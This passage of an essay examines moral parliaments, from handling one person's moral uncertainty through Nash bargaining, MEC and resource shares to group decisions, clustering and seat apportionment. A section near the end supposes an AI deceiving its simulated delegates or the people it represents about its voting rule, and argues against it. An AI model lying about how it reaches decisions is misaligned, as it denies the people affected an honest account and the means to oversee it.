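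Normalized MEC can be sensitive to options that nobody would choose. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah must choose between grant applications and splits his credence between two kinds of utilitarianism.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
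| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has 50% credence in each theory and normalizes each by the difference between its best and worst applications. Without the migraine research, eradicating the disease ranks first. Adding it extends the first theory's scale down to −50, which shrinks the normalized differences between the other three applications on that theory. Cash for poor communities then wins narrowly, although no one considers the migraine research a serious contender.

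The weighted Nash solution makes the same switch if the disagreement point is the worst available outcome. Both methods avoid the switch if Abdullah sets the scale or the disagreement point while ignoring every option that all the theories rank below the same alternative. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the two methods do about equally well in this respect.

Normalized MEC may have the same problem with Jenny's decisions. If she normalizes each decision separately, both theories have equal stakes in each one and the options tie. Citing unpublished work by Lloyd, Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that the normalized version has its own problem with separate decisions. So the clear advantage that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt claim for MEC here seems to belong to versions with a common scale that stays fixed between decisions. Bargaining was meant to avoid the need for such a scale.

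Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict has shifted. Their 2019 draft tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of MEC, because of how it treats gambles and because its results depend on how decisions are grouped. The abstract of their 2023 working paper still calls MEC superior, but the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 concludes that bargaining is neither obviously better than MEC nor clearly worse. The published article still includes the objections about randomizing and grouping, so the change seems to be in how much weight Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give them.

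### Giving each theory a share of the resources

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, reached the opposite conclusion to the 2019 draft and tentatively preferred bargaining to MEC. He wanted to explain why a donor who is unsure about morality might divide her money between causes. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has defended a similar practice, which it calls worldview diversification. Plant proposed giving each theory a share of the person's money and time equal to her credence in it, and letting the theories trade.

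Kaczmarek and colleagues model bargaining between moral theories formally in their Moral Marketplace Theory. In their basic case, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and according to each theory, its own cause does five times as much good per dollar as the other. The first theory's representative spends 60% of the money on deworming, and the second's spends 40% on soup kitchens. Neither can offer the other a better deal, so on this theory Jane should split her money that way. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) would have her give everything to deworming, if the two theories' scales of value were comparable.

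This model differs from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's in its disagreement point. If talks fail, each representative spends its own share. The model uses Nash's original formula, without exponents, because the credences already determine each representative's share.

Trade becomes useful when the theories favor causes that work against each other. In a second case, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favors a fertility program because it would create more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and so favors contraception. If each representative spends half the money on its own program, the two programs cancel out. Under both theories, bed nets against malaria do some good, though less than the program each theory favors.

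Kaczmarek and colleagues give the utilitarian 10 points if all the money goes to fertility, −10 if it goes to contraception, and 3 if it goes to bed nets. The anti-natalist's scores are −10, 10 and 3. With no deal, each expects 0. If they agree to spend everything on bed nets, each gets 3 and the product of their scores is 9, the highest possible. Neither would buy bed nets alone, because each does better by canceling the other's spending, so they need a binding contract.

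Plant noticed that such a deal might fail if the shares were very unequal. A theory with £1,000 might prefer to fund its own program and let a theory with £1 cancel out a tiny part of it. But the two could still agree to spend £1 each on the third cause. The remaining £999 would have the same effect as before, and both theories would gain £2 of spending on something they value. As long as the programs cancel pound for pound, some deal is always possible.

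The model also limits how much an uncertain person is morally required to sacrifice. Suppose George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car but could use the money to save a child's life. He mostly believes that donating it would be admirable but not required, though he has some credence in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that he must donate it. Under MEC, George seems bound to donate everything, because donating is certainly permissible and buying the car might be gravely wrong. Under the Marketplace, he need give only the share of his money allotted to Singer's view. Plant suggests that someone with 10% credence in that view would give away around 10% of their resources.

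This result is less clearly good. Plant also considers someone with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is fine. He thinks she should eat a salad instead, because the more relaxed theory would concede the meal in return for something else later, such as more charity work. George's relaxed theory has equally little at stake in whether he donates, so a similar deal should be possible for him. If it is, the model is more demanding than its defenders hope.

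Many moral choices can't be divided the way money can. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in it, and let the theories make agreements before the draw. In their example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals, so splitting resources doesn't always work.

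Singer's view values a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, while the philosopher Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view, in this example, values a canary's life a quarter as much as a giraffe's. If the two views have equal credence, an even lottery between saving the canaries and saving the giraffes is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth more on both views, 16 on Singer's and 8 on Kagan's, so both representatives agree to block neither, whoever wins the draw.

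Sometimes the theories can't reach an agreement. Suppose someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence that doing so would violate his rights. The lottery gives a 10% chance that she pushes him. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that one of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They offer an alternative in which the person takes the most probable result instead of drawing lots. This is the same as Bostrom's as-if lottery and has the same weakness when the theories can't agree.

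A more basic question is why credence should give a theory property. Kaczmarek and colleagues appeal to how people trade when they know who owns what, but people in a real market have some claim to what they own. A theory that is probably false has no obvious claim to a tenth of Jane's fortune. Their strongest argument is that proportional splitting seems right to many people in cases like hers, and readers who don't share that reaction have less reason to accept the model.

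### The same credences under different rules

Newberry and Ord suggest that most of these methods can be described as parliaments with different procedures. "My favorite theory" is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. MEC is one in which delegates honestly score every option without making deals, and the option with the highest total wins. The next table shows how much the procedure matters in the fertility example. It lists how Jane would divide each $100 if she had 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in anti-natalism, using the same scores as above.

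| Rule | Fertility | Contraception | Bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| My favorite theory | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| MEC, treating the scores as a common scale | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Weighted Nash, worst-case disagreement point | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Weighted Nash, lottery as disagreement point | $17 | $0 | $83 |
| Resource shares without trade | $60 | $40 | $0 |
| Resource shares with trade | $12 | $0 | $88 |

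The two rows in which Jane gives a little to fertility differ because her credences count twice in one and only once in the other. When the weighted formula uses the lottery, utilitarianism's 60% credence both raises its exponent and improves its disagreement point. In the resource-share model, it improves only the disagreement point, so utilitarianism gets slightly less.

Only the MEC row depends on comparing the two theories' units. If the utilitarian scores were ten times as large, MEC would move all $100 from bed nets to fertility, and every other row would stay the same. Jane would need to know which set of scores was right before she could use MEC, while the bargaining rules would require her to choose a disagreement point.

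Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built the Moral Parliament Tool to compare rules for combining one person's credences in moral theories while keeping those credences fixed.

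## From one uncertain person to many people who disagree

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* (Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, 2025 or later) adapts the Moral Parliament Tool for public bodies that must spend a health budget on behalf of citizens who disagree about ethics. Each delegate represents a participant rather than a theory that one person finds partly convincing. The calculations hardly change, but several of the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

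Suppose a housing cooperative of 100 people cooks one dinner each evening, and every member is certain of one of the four views in Kira's table. The cooperative's parliament has the same seats as hers: 40 for human welfare, 30 for vertebrates, 10 for all animals and 20 against pork.

### Credence and equal say

Kira's ten seats for the view that clams matter reflect her credence in it, whereas the cooperative's ten belong to members who each have as much claim to a say as anyone else.

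New arguments and evidence therefore affect the two cases differently. If Kira hears an argument that convinces her clams don't matter, she moves those ten seats to the vertebrate view and nobody has grounds to complain. If the same argument convinces ninety members of the cooperative, the other ten keep their votes, and the ninety can only try to persuade them.

Groups that differ in an important way can also have the same seat counts. If all 100 members were as uncertain as Kira, pooling their credences would again produce 40, 30, 10 and 20 seats. But they would all have the same opinion about dinner, and any choice that was reasonable for Kira would be reasonable for each of them. If the members are instead certain and disagree, serving the pie means overruling sixty people.

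Clatterbuck and colleagues allow for both kinds of weight. If a participant is evenly divided between two moral outlooks, she gets one delegate for each outlook, and every other participant gets two. Her uncertainty divides her share of the votes without changing its size. That seems the right way to combine the two weights, provided the group accepts that everyone should have an equal say.

Allocating seats by credence can also exclude views that a headcount would include. Kira gives no seats to the view that it is good to hurt one's neighbors, because she has no credence in it, but in a parliament of people anyone who holds that view has a seat. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that some people want to harm others, and that many have preferences about other people's sexuality or private behavior. Counting all these preferences automatically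 could restrict the freedom of the people they concern.

The obvious remedy is to protect some rights from being voted away. Gabriel thinks new technologies may need such limits even where a harmful practice has wide support. But someone has to set the limits, and people who lose seats or options as a result will want to know why.

### People learn the rule

Kira can imagine delegates who never learn that the as-if lottery is fake, but the cooperative's members would notice within weeks that a dish with 30 votes never gets cooked. A majority bloc would then stop making concessions.

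However, knowing the rule sometimes helps. In one of the votes on Kira's dinner, the pie won with 40 votes because her delegates believed in the lottery and split the other 60 between linguine and curry. In the cooperative, the thirty who preferred linguine would know the rule and switch to curry, which would win by 60 votes to 40. So the false belief hurts a majority that has split its votes, although it helps a minority that needs concessions from a majority.

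The cooperative has to hold a real lottery if it wants everyone to have a reason to bargain. A lottery is easier to accept for dinner, which can be drawn every night, than for a large decision that gets only one draw, such as whether a town should flood a valley for a reservoir. If no one made deals and the twenty opponents of pork chose curry, the members would eat pie about two nights in five and each of the other dishes about three nights in ten, so every group would regularly get its way.

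### Lying about preferences

The thirty who switch to curry are voting against their real favorite because it gets them a better result. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost every voting rule sometimes gives voters a reason to do this. Their theorem covers rules that don't use chance, let people rank the options in any order, and have at least three options that could win. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets her favorite of the options that could win, or somebody can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

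The theorem doesn't show how common those situations are or whether voters would recognize them. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie.

In 1977, Gibbard asked whether chance could solve the problem. He proved that if a rule based on rankings never rewards lying, it must be a lottery over simpler rules. Under each of these, either a single voter controls the outcome or only two options can ever win. If there are at least three options, and an option can never win when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, the only such lottery is random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding the outcome.

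The cooperative's dinner shows why random dictatorship is safe from strategic voting. If the lottery is actually held and the thirty switch from linguine to curry, the pie still has a 40% chance. They only move a 30% chance from a dish they like more to one they like less.

But Gibbard's result covers people who vote without making deals. Bargaining before the vote, which Newberry and Ord consider essential, gives people a new reason to lie, because someone who pretends to dislike a compromise may get better terms.

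The Nash solution has this weakness too. Suppose two equal groups give their scores to a computer that applies the formula, with an even lottery between their favorites as the disagreement point. Each group scores its own favorite at 1, the other's favorite at 0, and a compromise at 0.7. If both score honestly, the computer picks the compromise.

| What the groups claim the compromise is worth | What the formula selects | First group really expects | Second group really expects |
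|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 (the truth) | The compromise | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 and 0.52 | The compromise with 88% probability, the second group's favorite with 12% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 0.52 and 0.52 | The compromise | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.49 and 0.49 | The original lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second group gains if it alone lies. If both groups tell the same lie, neither gains, and if both exaggerate a little more, the computer finds no deal that improves on the lottery, so both lose. This can't happen in Kira's parliament because she fills in every theory's scores herself and has no reason to cheat.

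### When people fail to agree

A group of people often has a real disagreement point, so nobody has to invent one for the model. If the members of the cooperative can't agree on dinner, each will eat separately or go without.

That makes the model more realistic and less fair. Suppose two members with equal weight are bargaining over the same three options, with the compromise again worth 0.7 to each. If they fail to agree, the first will go to a restaurant, which is worth 0.6 to him, and the second will eat plain bread, which is worth 0.1 to her. The Nash solution is a lottery that gives the first member's favorite a 26% chance and the compromise a 74% chance. His expected value is 0.78 and hers is 0.52, although they have equal weight, because he can afford a better meal if they fail to agree.

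The cooperative could ignore the restaurant and use the even lottery as the disagreement point, and both members would then get 0.7. The member who could eat out might accept that, since it still beats the restaurant, but he would leave if the restaurant were worth 0.8 to him. A theory can't leave Kira's parliament, so she can choose whatever disagreement point seems fair. A real group can do so only if it can keep its members from leaving or make staying worthwhile. People can also threaten to make failure to agree worse for each other.

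### What a group owes the people who lose

Gabriel starts from what the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and evidence and argument alone are unlikely to bring them to agree. Even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful AI system would impose it on people who reject it.

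Gabriel adds in a footnote that the parliamentary model doesn't solve this problem, because someone who used it would still have to justify the result to people with different, equally reasonable credences. He is right about a parliament built from one person's credences. If Kira cooked for the whole cooperative and used her moral parliament to choose the menu, the other members could ask why her credences should determine what they eat.

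Giving every member a seat answers that question, but it doesn't settle whether the losers should accept the result. Kira doesn't have to explain the result to a theory her parliament rejects, but a person who loses a vote can ask for an explanation. Saying that more people wanted something else may be good enough on most evenings, but it is a poor answer to someone who loses every evening.

Gabriel favors looking for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for one subject while each has their own religious or philosophical reasons for accepting them. A bargain is weaker. If the cooperative settles on curry, sixty members can defend a meatless dinner on principle, though for different reasons. The other forty agree to it only because of what they got in return, and if twenty more members came to share the forty's view, the forty would have no reason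 to keep the deal. But a consensus may not exist, and people who can't agree on principles may still be able to strike a bargain.

### What still works

The parliament still doesn't need a common scale. Each person's power comes from a vote, so nobody has to work out whether a vegetarian's objection to pie is stronger than someone else's enjoyment of it.

A member also gains nothing by claiming that every dinner is a matter of life and death, because she still has only one vote, and inflating all her scores equally doesn't help her under the Nash solution. But a member who exaggerates selectively can gain, as the second group did by claiming that the compromise was worth 0.52.

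Doing without a common scale is also less attractive when the parties are people. Two moral theories may have no common scale, but we can say that a severe shellfish allergy matters more than a mild dislike of lentils. If the allergic member has one vote like everyone else, she may have to give up her say over other dinners to get protection that most people would think she should have anyway.

### Proposals to make a parliament an AI system's goal

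Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, proposed a simulated parliament of stakeholders because he worries that an AI with a single value system would take those values to an extreme or preserve the moral mistakes of its time. An advanced AI built in the 1960s, for example, would have reflected the racism and sexism common then.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks imagines utilitarian delegates who want to replace humanity with digital life because humans use resources inefficiently. Kantian delegates firmly oppose this, but they don't care whether people live well. The two sides agree that the AI will keep humans alive and make their lives as good as possible. Hendrycks thinks this would leave people much better off than if either side alone were in charge, though he doesn't claim that a parliament guarantees a good result.

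The example shows how trade can help, but its delegates represent theories, so humanity's survival depends on what philosophical schools will trade. If the delegates represented people, almost all of them would vote against replacing humanity, and no one would need to offer the utilitarians anything in return. The virtue ethicists play no part in the deal. If they also opposed replacement, they and the Kantians would have a majority without making any concession.

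In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and two colleagues apply the proposal more clearly to people. Like Gabriel, they start from reasonable pluralism, and they suggest that AI systems could "emulate a parliament representing different stakeholders" to make decisions in real time. They also want these systems to respond as moral views change. In a parliament of people, that means waiting for people to change their minds. This creates a risk, because an AI that takes its instructions from people's views could change those instructions by persuading them.

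In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what goal to give an extremely powerful AI and discussed a different idea, coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes broadly agreed and hold back where they still conflicted.

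One objection is that combining everyone's values would be like mixing everyone's favorite dishes into one stew. Bostrom replies that people with different favorite dishes can still agree that food shouldn't be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning and leave the cooking to them. But the cooperative would still have to choose a dish, and whoever does the shopping may end up choosing it for the members. A parliament is meant for disagreements like this one, where a single decision has to cover everybody.

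Two of the arguments Bostrom reports for the proposal would also support a parliament of all people. The programmers would share their influence over the future with everyone, and rival groups would have less reason to fight over who builds the AI first.

Another of Bostrom's arguments, this one for coherent extrapolated volition, would not carry over. He imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist, neither of whom would be happy with a compromise such as letting girls go to school only until ninth grade. Both could accept coherent extrapolated volition, because each expects that better-informed people would come to share their view. At least one of them must be wrong, so their agreement rests partly on a mistake, as the delegates' agreement does in the as-if lottery, although unlike the delegates they have not been deceived.

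A parliament would offer the two worldviews the sort of compromise that neither wants. The choice of delegates would also matter a great deal. If the delegates represented only the two worldviews, they could trade away girls' schooling without consulting any girls. Bostrom raises a similar question about whose wishes an AI should consider, and lists people with severe dementia, future people, animals and digital minds among the difficult cases.

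Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes Yudkowsky's proposal as one for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. A moral parliament requires similar confidence, because an AI that misunderstood people's values, or how they would bargain, would carry out the decisions of a parliament that did not represent them.

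### Who would accept the result?

Clatterbuck and colleagues come closest to a working version. They note that panels of citizens are expensive, that a representative sample is hard to recruit, and that groups that are already influential may dominate the discussion. Their tool would instead record each participant's moral priorities, such as how much weight to give children or people who are badly off. Experts would judge what each project achieves. The software would then calculate how much each participant should value each project and combine the results.

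They tested it on six invented participants. In one case, a local government has a COVID-19 grant and can spend it on air filters in schools, mask enforcement, antiviral drugs for hospitals, research on a better vaccine, or a vaccination campaign. Each participant has one seat.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| My favorite theory | None, because all six outlooks tie for first place |
| MEC | All the money goes to vaccine research |
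| Choose the result that is best for the least satisfied participant | An almost even split among all five projects |
| Each participant approves any number of budgets | Only the two vaccine projects get money, in a budget that half the participants approve |
| Participants rank the projects and award points by rank | The vaccination campaign wins |
| Each participant spends an equal share | The money goes to a range of projects, but none goes to mask rules |

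MEC gives the whole budget to vaccine research because two participants, a utilitarian and one who wants to transform the health system, favor it so strongly. Kira could choose whichever rule seemed most sensible to her, but a government that chose MEC here would be choosing those two participants' favorite project, and the other four could reasonably object.

The choice of rule matters less if each extra dollar does less good than the last. Under that assumption, Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that MEC gives only a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects.

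Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking participants which rules they consider fair, and having them compare the results without knowing which rule produced them. That would be a useful test, but a group that disagreed about the rules would need another rule for choosing among them. Newberry and Ord warn that specifying a parliament completely may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. This is awkward for a theory of one person's choices and more serious for a group, because the parliament was supposed to solve that problem for them.

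People might also reject the tool's recommendations. A participant may say that children should come first and then object to the project that the tool picks on that basis. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether her stated principles or her reaction to the project should count. If she had chosen a human representative, she could ask for an explanation and replace the representative if the explanation was unconvincing.

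Some evidence suggests that people don't mind software that infers their values. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a study in which Lee and others modeled people's views on how a food bank should distribute donations. The models inferred from people's choices between pairs of options were more accurate than the rules people wrote themselves, and people preferred the inferred models. But predicting a choice between two deliveries is easier than predicting what someone's general moral outlook implies about a new problem.

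The tool also has trouble with absolute prohibitions, because it adds up the features that each participant values. It would treat the twenty members who think pork is forbidden as merely disliking it, so a large enough benefit could outweigh their objection. Clatterbuck and colleagues hope work on turning such prohibitions into scores will help. They say the tool should support human deliberation and not fully replace it. That seems right for now, since invented participants can't say whether they accept the result.

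### An AI that deceives the people it represents

An AI system could try to keep the as-if lottery by deceiving only its simulated delegates. The people they represent would know that the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates would believe that a lottery decides.

The people would have good reason to object, because the false belief can harm either group, as the example with 55 and 45 seats showed. It is as if a mediator had lied to someone's lawyer to get a settlement. Each group would want its own delegates to know the real rule, and once the larger group's delegates knew it, they would stop making concessions.

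Alternatively, the AI could deceive the people as well. It would then have to lie whenever someone asked how it counted the votes, and anyone who kept a record of its decisions could eventually catch it. Hendrycks discusses honesty as a safety measure in the work that proposes the parliament. If an AI asserts only what it believes, people can ask about its plans and find out about dangerous ones. He doubts that honesty would be enough, but an AI that had to lie about its voting rule would not offer even that protection.

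People could agree to the deception before they knew which group they would belong to. But if so, they could also agree to a real lottery or to the two-ballot method of Heitzig and Simmons, and neither requires misleading anyone.

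## Who gets a delegate: each person or each cluster of values

The cooperative could give each of its 100 members a seat, or it could seat four delegates, one for each view about dinner, and let them bargain. Power-sharing states do something similar to the second when they guarantee places in government to their main communities. If seats go to groups instead of people, sorting the members differently can change a member's power even if nobody's opinion changes.

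### Counting the same view twice

A rule has clone independence if splitting one value system into identical copies with the same total weight doesn't change the rule's result. "My favorite theory" lacks this property, since 10% credence in egoism can beat 90% credence in utilitarianism if utilitarianism is split into ten theories with 9% each.

The weighted Nash solution gives the same result when a theory is split into copies that share its credence, because the copies' exponents add up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write this as x^α × x^β = x^(α+β), where x is the theory's gain. If ten copies of utilitarianism have 9% credence each, their factors of x^0.09 multiply to x^0.9, the same as for one theory with 90% credence.

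Without the exponents, a theory gains by being split into several parties. Suppose someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism is dividing $100 between charity and herself. The utilitarian theory values only the money that goes to charity, and the egoist theory values only the money she keeps. Both theories get nothing if bargaining fails. The weighted formula gives charity $90 however many parties represent utilitarianism. Nash's original formula, which counts every party equally, gives charity $50 if utilitarianism is one party and about $91 if it is ten.

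Newberry and Ord argue that party labels also make no difference to delegates who vote as individuals, provided that the ten varieties of utilitarianism all have the same view of the choice at hand.

Suppose there are ten varieties of utilitarianism with nine delegates each, and the egoists have ten delegates. Each variety scores its own favorite option at 1, the other varieties' favorites at 0.95, and the egoists' favorite at 0. If everyone votes for their favorite, a real lottery selects a utilitarian option 90% of the time. Under Bostrom's as-if lottery, the option with the most votes wins, so the egoists' favorite wins with ten votes to nine for each of the others.

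Like the sixty delegates who opposed Kira's pie, utilitarians who believe in the lottery have no reason to unite behind one of their existing options. They would unite behind a new option only if every variety of utilitarianism scored it above about 0.955. Otherwise the as-if lottery brings back the problem that the parliament was supposed to solve.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

If a party gains power by splitting, parties should lose power by merging. Suppose three people must agree on how to divide $90 and get nothing if they don't. Nash's original formula gives them $30 each. If two of them bargain as one party, the formula gives $45 to the third person and $45 to the pair, who get $22.50 each.

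The economist John Harsanyi pointed out this paradox in 1977. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one, which helps the outsiders. Weights can remove the paradox. If the pair's gain has an exponent of 2/3 and the outsider's has 1/3, the pair get $60, so nobody gains or loses from the merger.

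The paradox doesn't arise in every negotiation. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but that it can when smaller groups can gain something on their own. Vidal-Puga gives an example in which two people can merge before they bargain with a third. If the two can earn 2.5 without the third, merging raises each one's expected share from 1.22 to 1.25. If they can earn only 2, merging lowers it from 1.135 to 1.125.

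In the model behind these figures, each group chooses a representative to make an offer, and a draw decides whose offer the others consider. Every group has the same chance in the draw, so people who join a group have fewer chances to propose. Vidal-Puga makes each group's chance proportional to its size. In the case where merging had lowered each share, it then raises each share to 1.167. In the journal version, Vidal-Puga (2012) finds that the paradox disappears in all "convex" games, in which a person adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

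Weighting groups by size is one of a family of solutions that Chae and Moulin (2004) derive from a few general conditions in *Bargaining among Groups*. In these solutions, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent. An exponent of 0 gives every group an equal voice, and an exponent of 1 gives every person one. An exponent of one half falls between the two, but it gives 90 people a power of about 9.5 if they form one group and a combined power of 30 if they form ten groups of 9. Only with an exponent of 1 does people's combined power stay the same however they divide into groups.

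A group with too little power may also split up. In Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's *Bargaining and membership*, members of a group choose whether to stay or bargain alone. If three people with shared values and one outsider must all agree, the paper's formulas give these shares.

| Who bargains | Outsider | First member to leave | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three as one party | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
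| One member alone, two together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Everyone alone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first of the three to leave the group doubles her share of the influence, and the remaining two then do better by separating as well. Unlike moral theories, people can split up to gain influence, so a community that knew each cluster got one delegate would have a strong incentive to present itself as several clusters.

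### Seating people or seating blocs

Clusters are more practical because they make bargaining manageable. A hundred members can form 4,950 pairs, each with a possible deal to make, while four blocs can form only six pairs. Weighting the blocs by size also gives them the right amount of power in total, but someone still has to decide what each bloc wants.

Suppose 53 of the 100 members form one cluster, and the cluster decides its position by majority vote. If 27 of them want the pie, the bloc casts 53 votes for it and wins under majority rule, though 73 members of the cooperative may have wanted something else. Choosing the dish by a lottery weighted by votes reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The pie has a 53% chance if the bloc votes as one and a 27% chance if members vote for themselves, because the bloc's total includes the votes of 26 members who oppose the pie.

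A cluster could require more than a bare majority before its delegate accepts a deal. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups dividing a fixed sum, where the members of each group must ratify the agreement. A group that needs a larger majority to ratify gets a larger share and divides it more equally among its members. Larger groups divide their share less equally. Requiring a larger majority would therefore protect minorities inside a cluster, but it would also give the cluster more power over the others for a reason unrelated to its size.

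Familiar labels don't reliably show who agrees with whom. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) analyzes how 434 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 16 key issues in 1984. Its method finds five main clusters among the two parties' members, with 145, 125, 83, 36 and 28 members, and factions within each party that differed on particular subjects. A parliament with one Democratic and one Republican delegate would have left those factions out.

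### Turning shares into seats

If each cluster has several delegates, the group needs an apportionment rule, a way of turning shares into whole numbers of seats. Suppose ten seats are divided among clusters with 53%, 24% and 23% of the people. Exact proportionality would give them 5.3, 2.4 and 2.3 seats.

Divisor rules award seats one at a time. For each seat, they divide every cluster's share by a number that rises as that cluster wins seats, and the cluster with the largest result gets the seat. The D'Hondt rule, which many countries use to elect parliaments, divides by 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Huntington–Hill rule, which the United States uses to divide House seats among the states, gives every cluster one seat and then divides by √(1 × 2) for the second, √(2 × 3) for the third, and so on. Here both rules split the first nine seats 5, 2 and 2, but they give the tenth to different clusters.

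| Rule | Claim of the 53% cluster to a sixth seat | Claim of the 24% cluster to a third | Claim of the 23% cluster to a third | Final seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 53 ÷ 6 = 8.83 | 24 ÷ 3 = 8.00 | 23 ÷ 3 = 7.67 | 6, 2, 2 |
| Huntington–Hill | 53 ÷ 5.48 = 9.68 | 24 ÷ 2.45 = 9.80 | 23 ÷ 2.45 = 9.39 | 5, 3, 2 |

Under majority rule, that seat decides whether the largest cluster can pass whatever it likes or has to find an ally.

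Rounding also undoes clone independence. Under D'Hondt, the two smaller clusters get four seats in total if they stand separately and five if they merge. Under Huntington–Hill, the largest cluster gets five seats if it stays whole and six in total if it splits into clusters of 27% and 26%.

A third divisor rule, Sainte-Laguë, divides each cluster's share by 1, 3, 5 and so on. It gives the last seat to the largest cluster, whose quotient is 4.82 against 4.80 for the next cluster. If the shares came from 1,000 people, moving one person from the largest cluster to the next would reverse the result.

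An imaginary parliament can have more delegates. Newberry and Ord handle fractions of a percent by enlarging the parliament until every theory has a whole number of seats, and a computer could give three delegates votes worth 53, 24 and 23. Rounding is a problem for panels of real people, or for any system limited to a few delegates.

### How software finds clusters, and how stable they are

Polis, an online platform, is the best-documented method for finding groups of opinion. Participants vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software places people with similar votes near each other on a two-dimensional map. As *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes, it then sorts them into as many as 100 small clusters and combines these into two to five groups. It chooses the number of groups using a silhouette score, which measures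 how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected the records of 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Of the 114 records that list a number of groups, 85 list two. A parliament built from two unequal groups would have a permanent majority. The frequency of two-group results is partly due to the software, which starts its search at two groups and so can't find that a public forms just one.

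Gelauff then recalculated the groups from the final votes, keeping Polis's other settings. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous result, so the order of events can affect the final groups. His recalculation started fresh and gave the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33, and fewer in 9. He doesn't claim his numbers are better. But when the same votes can produce two groups or four, the votes alone don't determine who should have a delegate.

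The votes are also incomplete. In a typical conversation, participants voted on about 30 of roughly 130 statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a common solution is to estimate the missing votes statistically from the votes of similar people.

The organizers also influence the result, because they write the opening statements and can reject the ones that participants add. Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it forms groups. Gelauff found that 29% of votes on the organizers' opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17% of votes on participants' statements. The organizers' choice of statements therefore probably has a large effect on which divisions appear.

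In 2023, the AI company Anthropic used Polis for Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up principles for a language model from the views of about 1,000 US adults. Polis found two groups of participants. Anthropic chose statements using a Polis score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the groups' rates of agreement with a statement. This is close to Nash's original formula, since each group counts equally whatever its size, and it has the same weakness.

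Suppose a statement's score is the product of each group's agreement rate. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement about privacy, while 70% and 60% agree with a statement about honesty, the privacy statement scores higher, by 0.45 to 0.42. If the software had divided the second group into two identical halves, the honesty statement would score higher, by 0.252 to 0.225, even though no votes had changed. Raising each group's rate to the power of its share of the participants before multiplying would prevent this.

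Other clustering methods have similar strengths and limits. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) groups simulated voters by how they ranked candidates. When an election had two camps of unequal size, every method found them, and the methods disagreed about only 1% to 4% of voters. The number of camps was harder to establish. In one set of simulations, a two-cluster grouping and a three-cluster grouping fitted the ballots equally well over part of the range tested. Methods like these seem dependable when a public has split into two clear camps, but they also give a parliament the least new information in that case.

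Clusters can be useful without having any power over decisions. Taiwan's vTaiwan consultation on regulating AI used Polis to identify five opinion groups, and moderators at a later workshop invited people from different groups to explain their reasoning. Someone placed in the wrong group might miss a turn to speak but wouldn't lose a vote.

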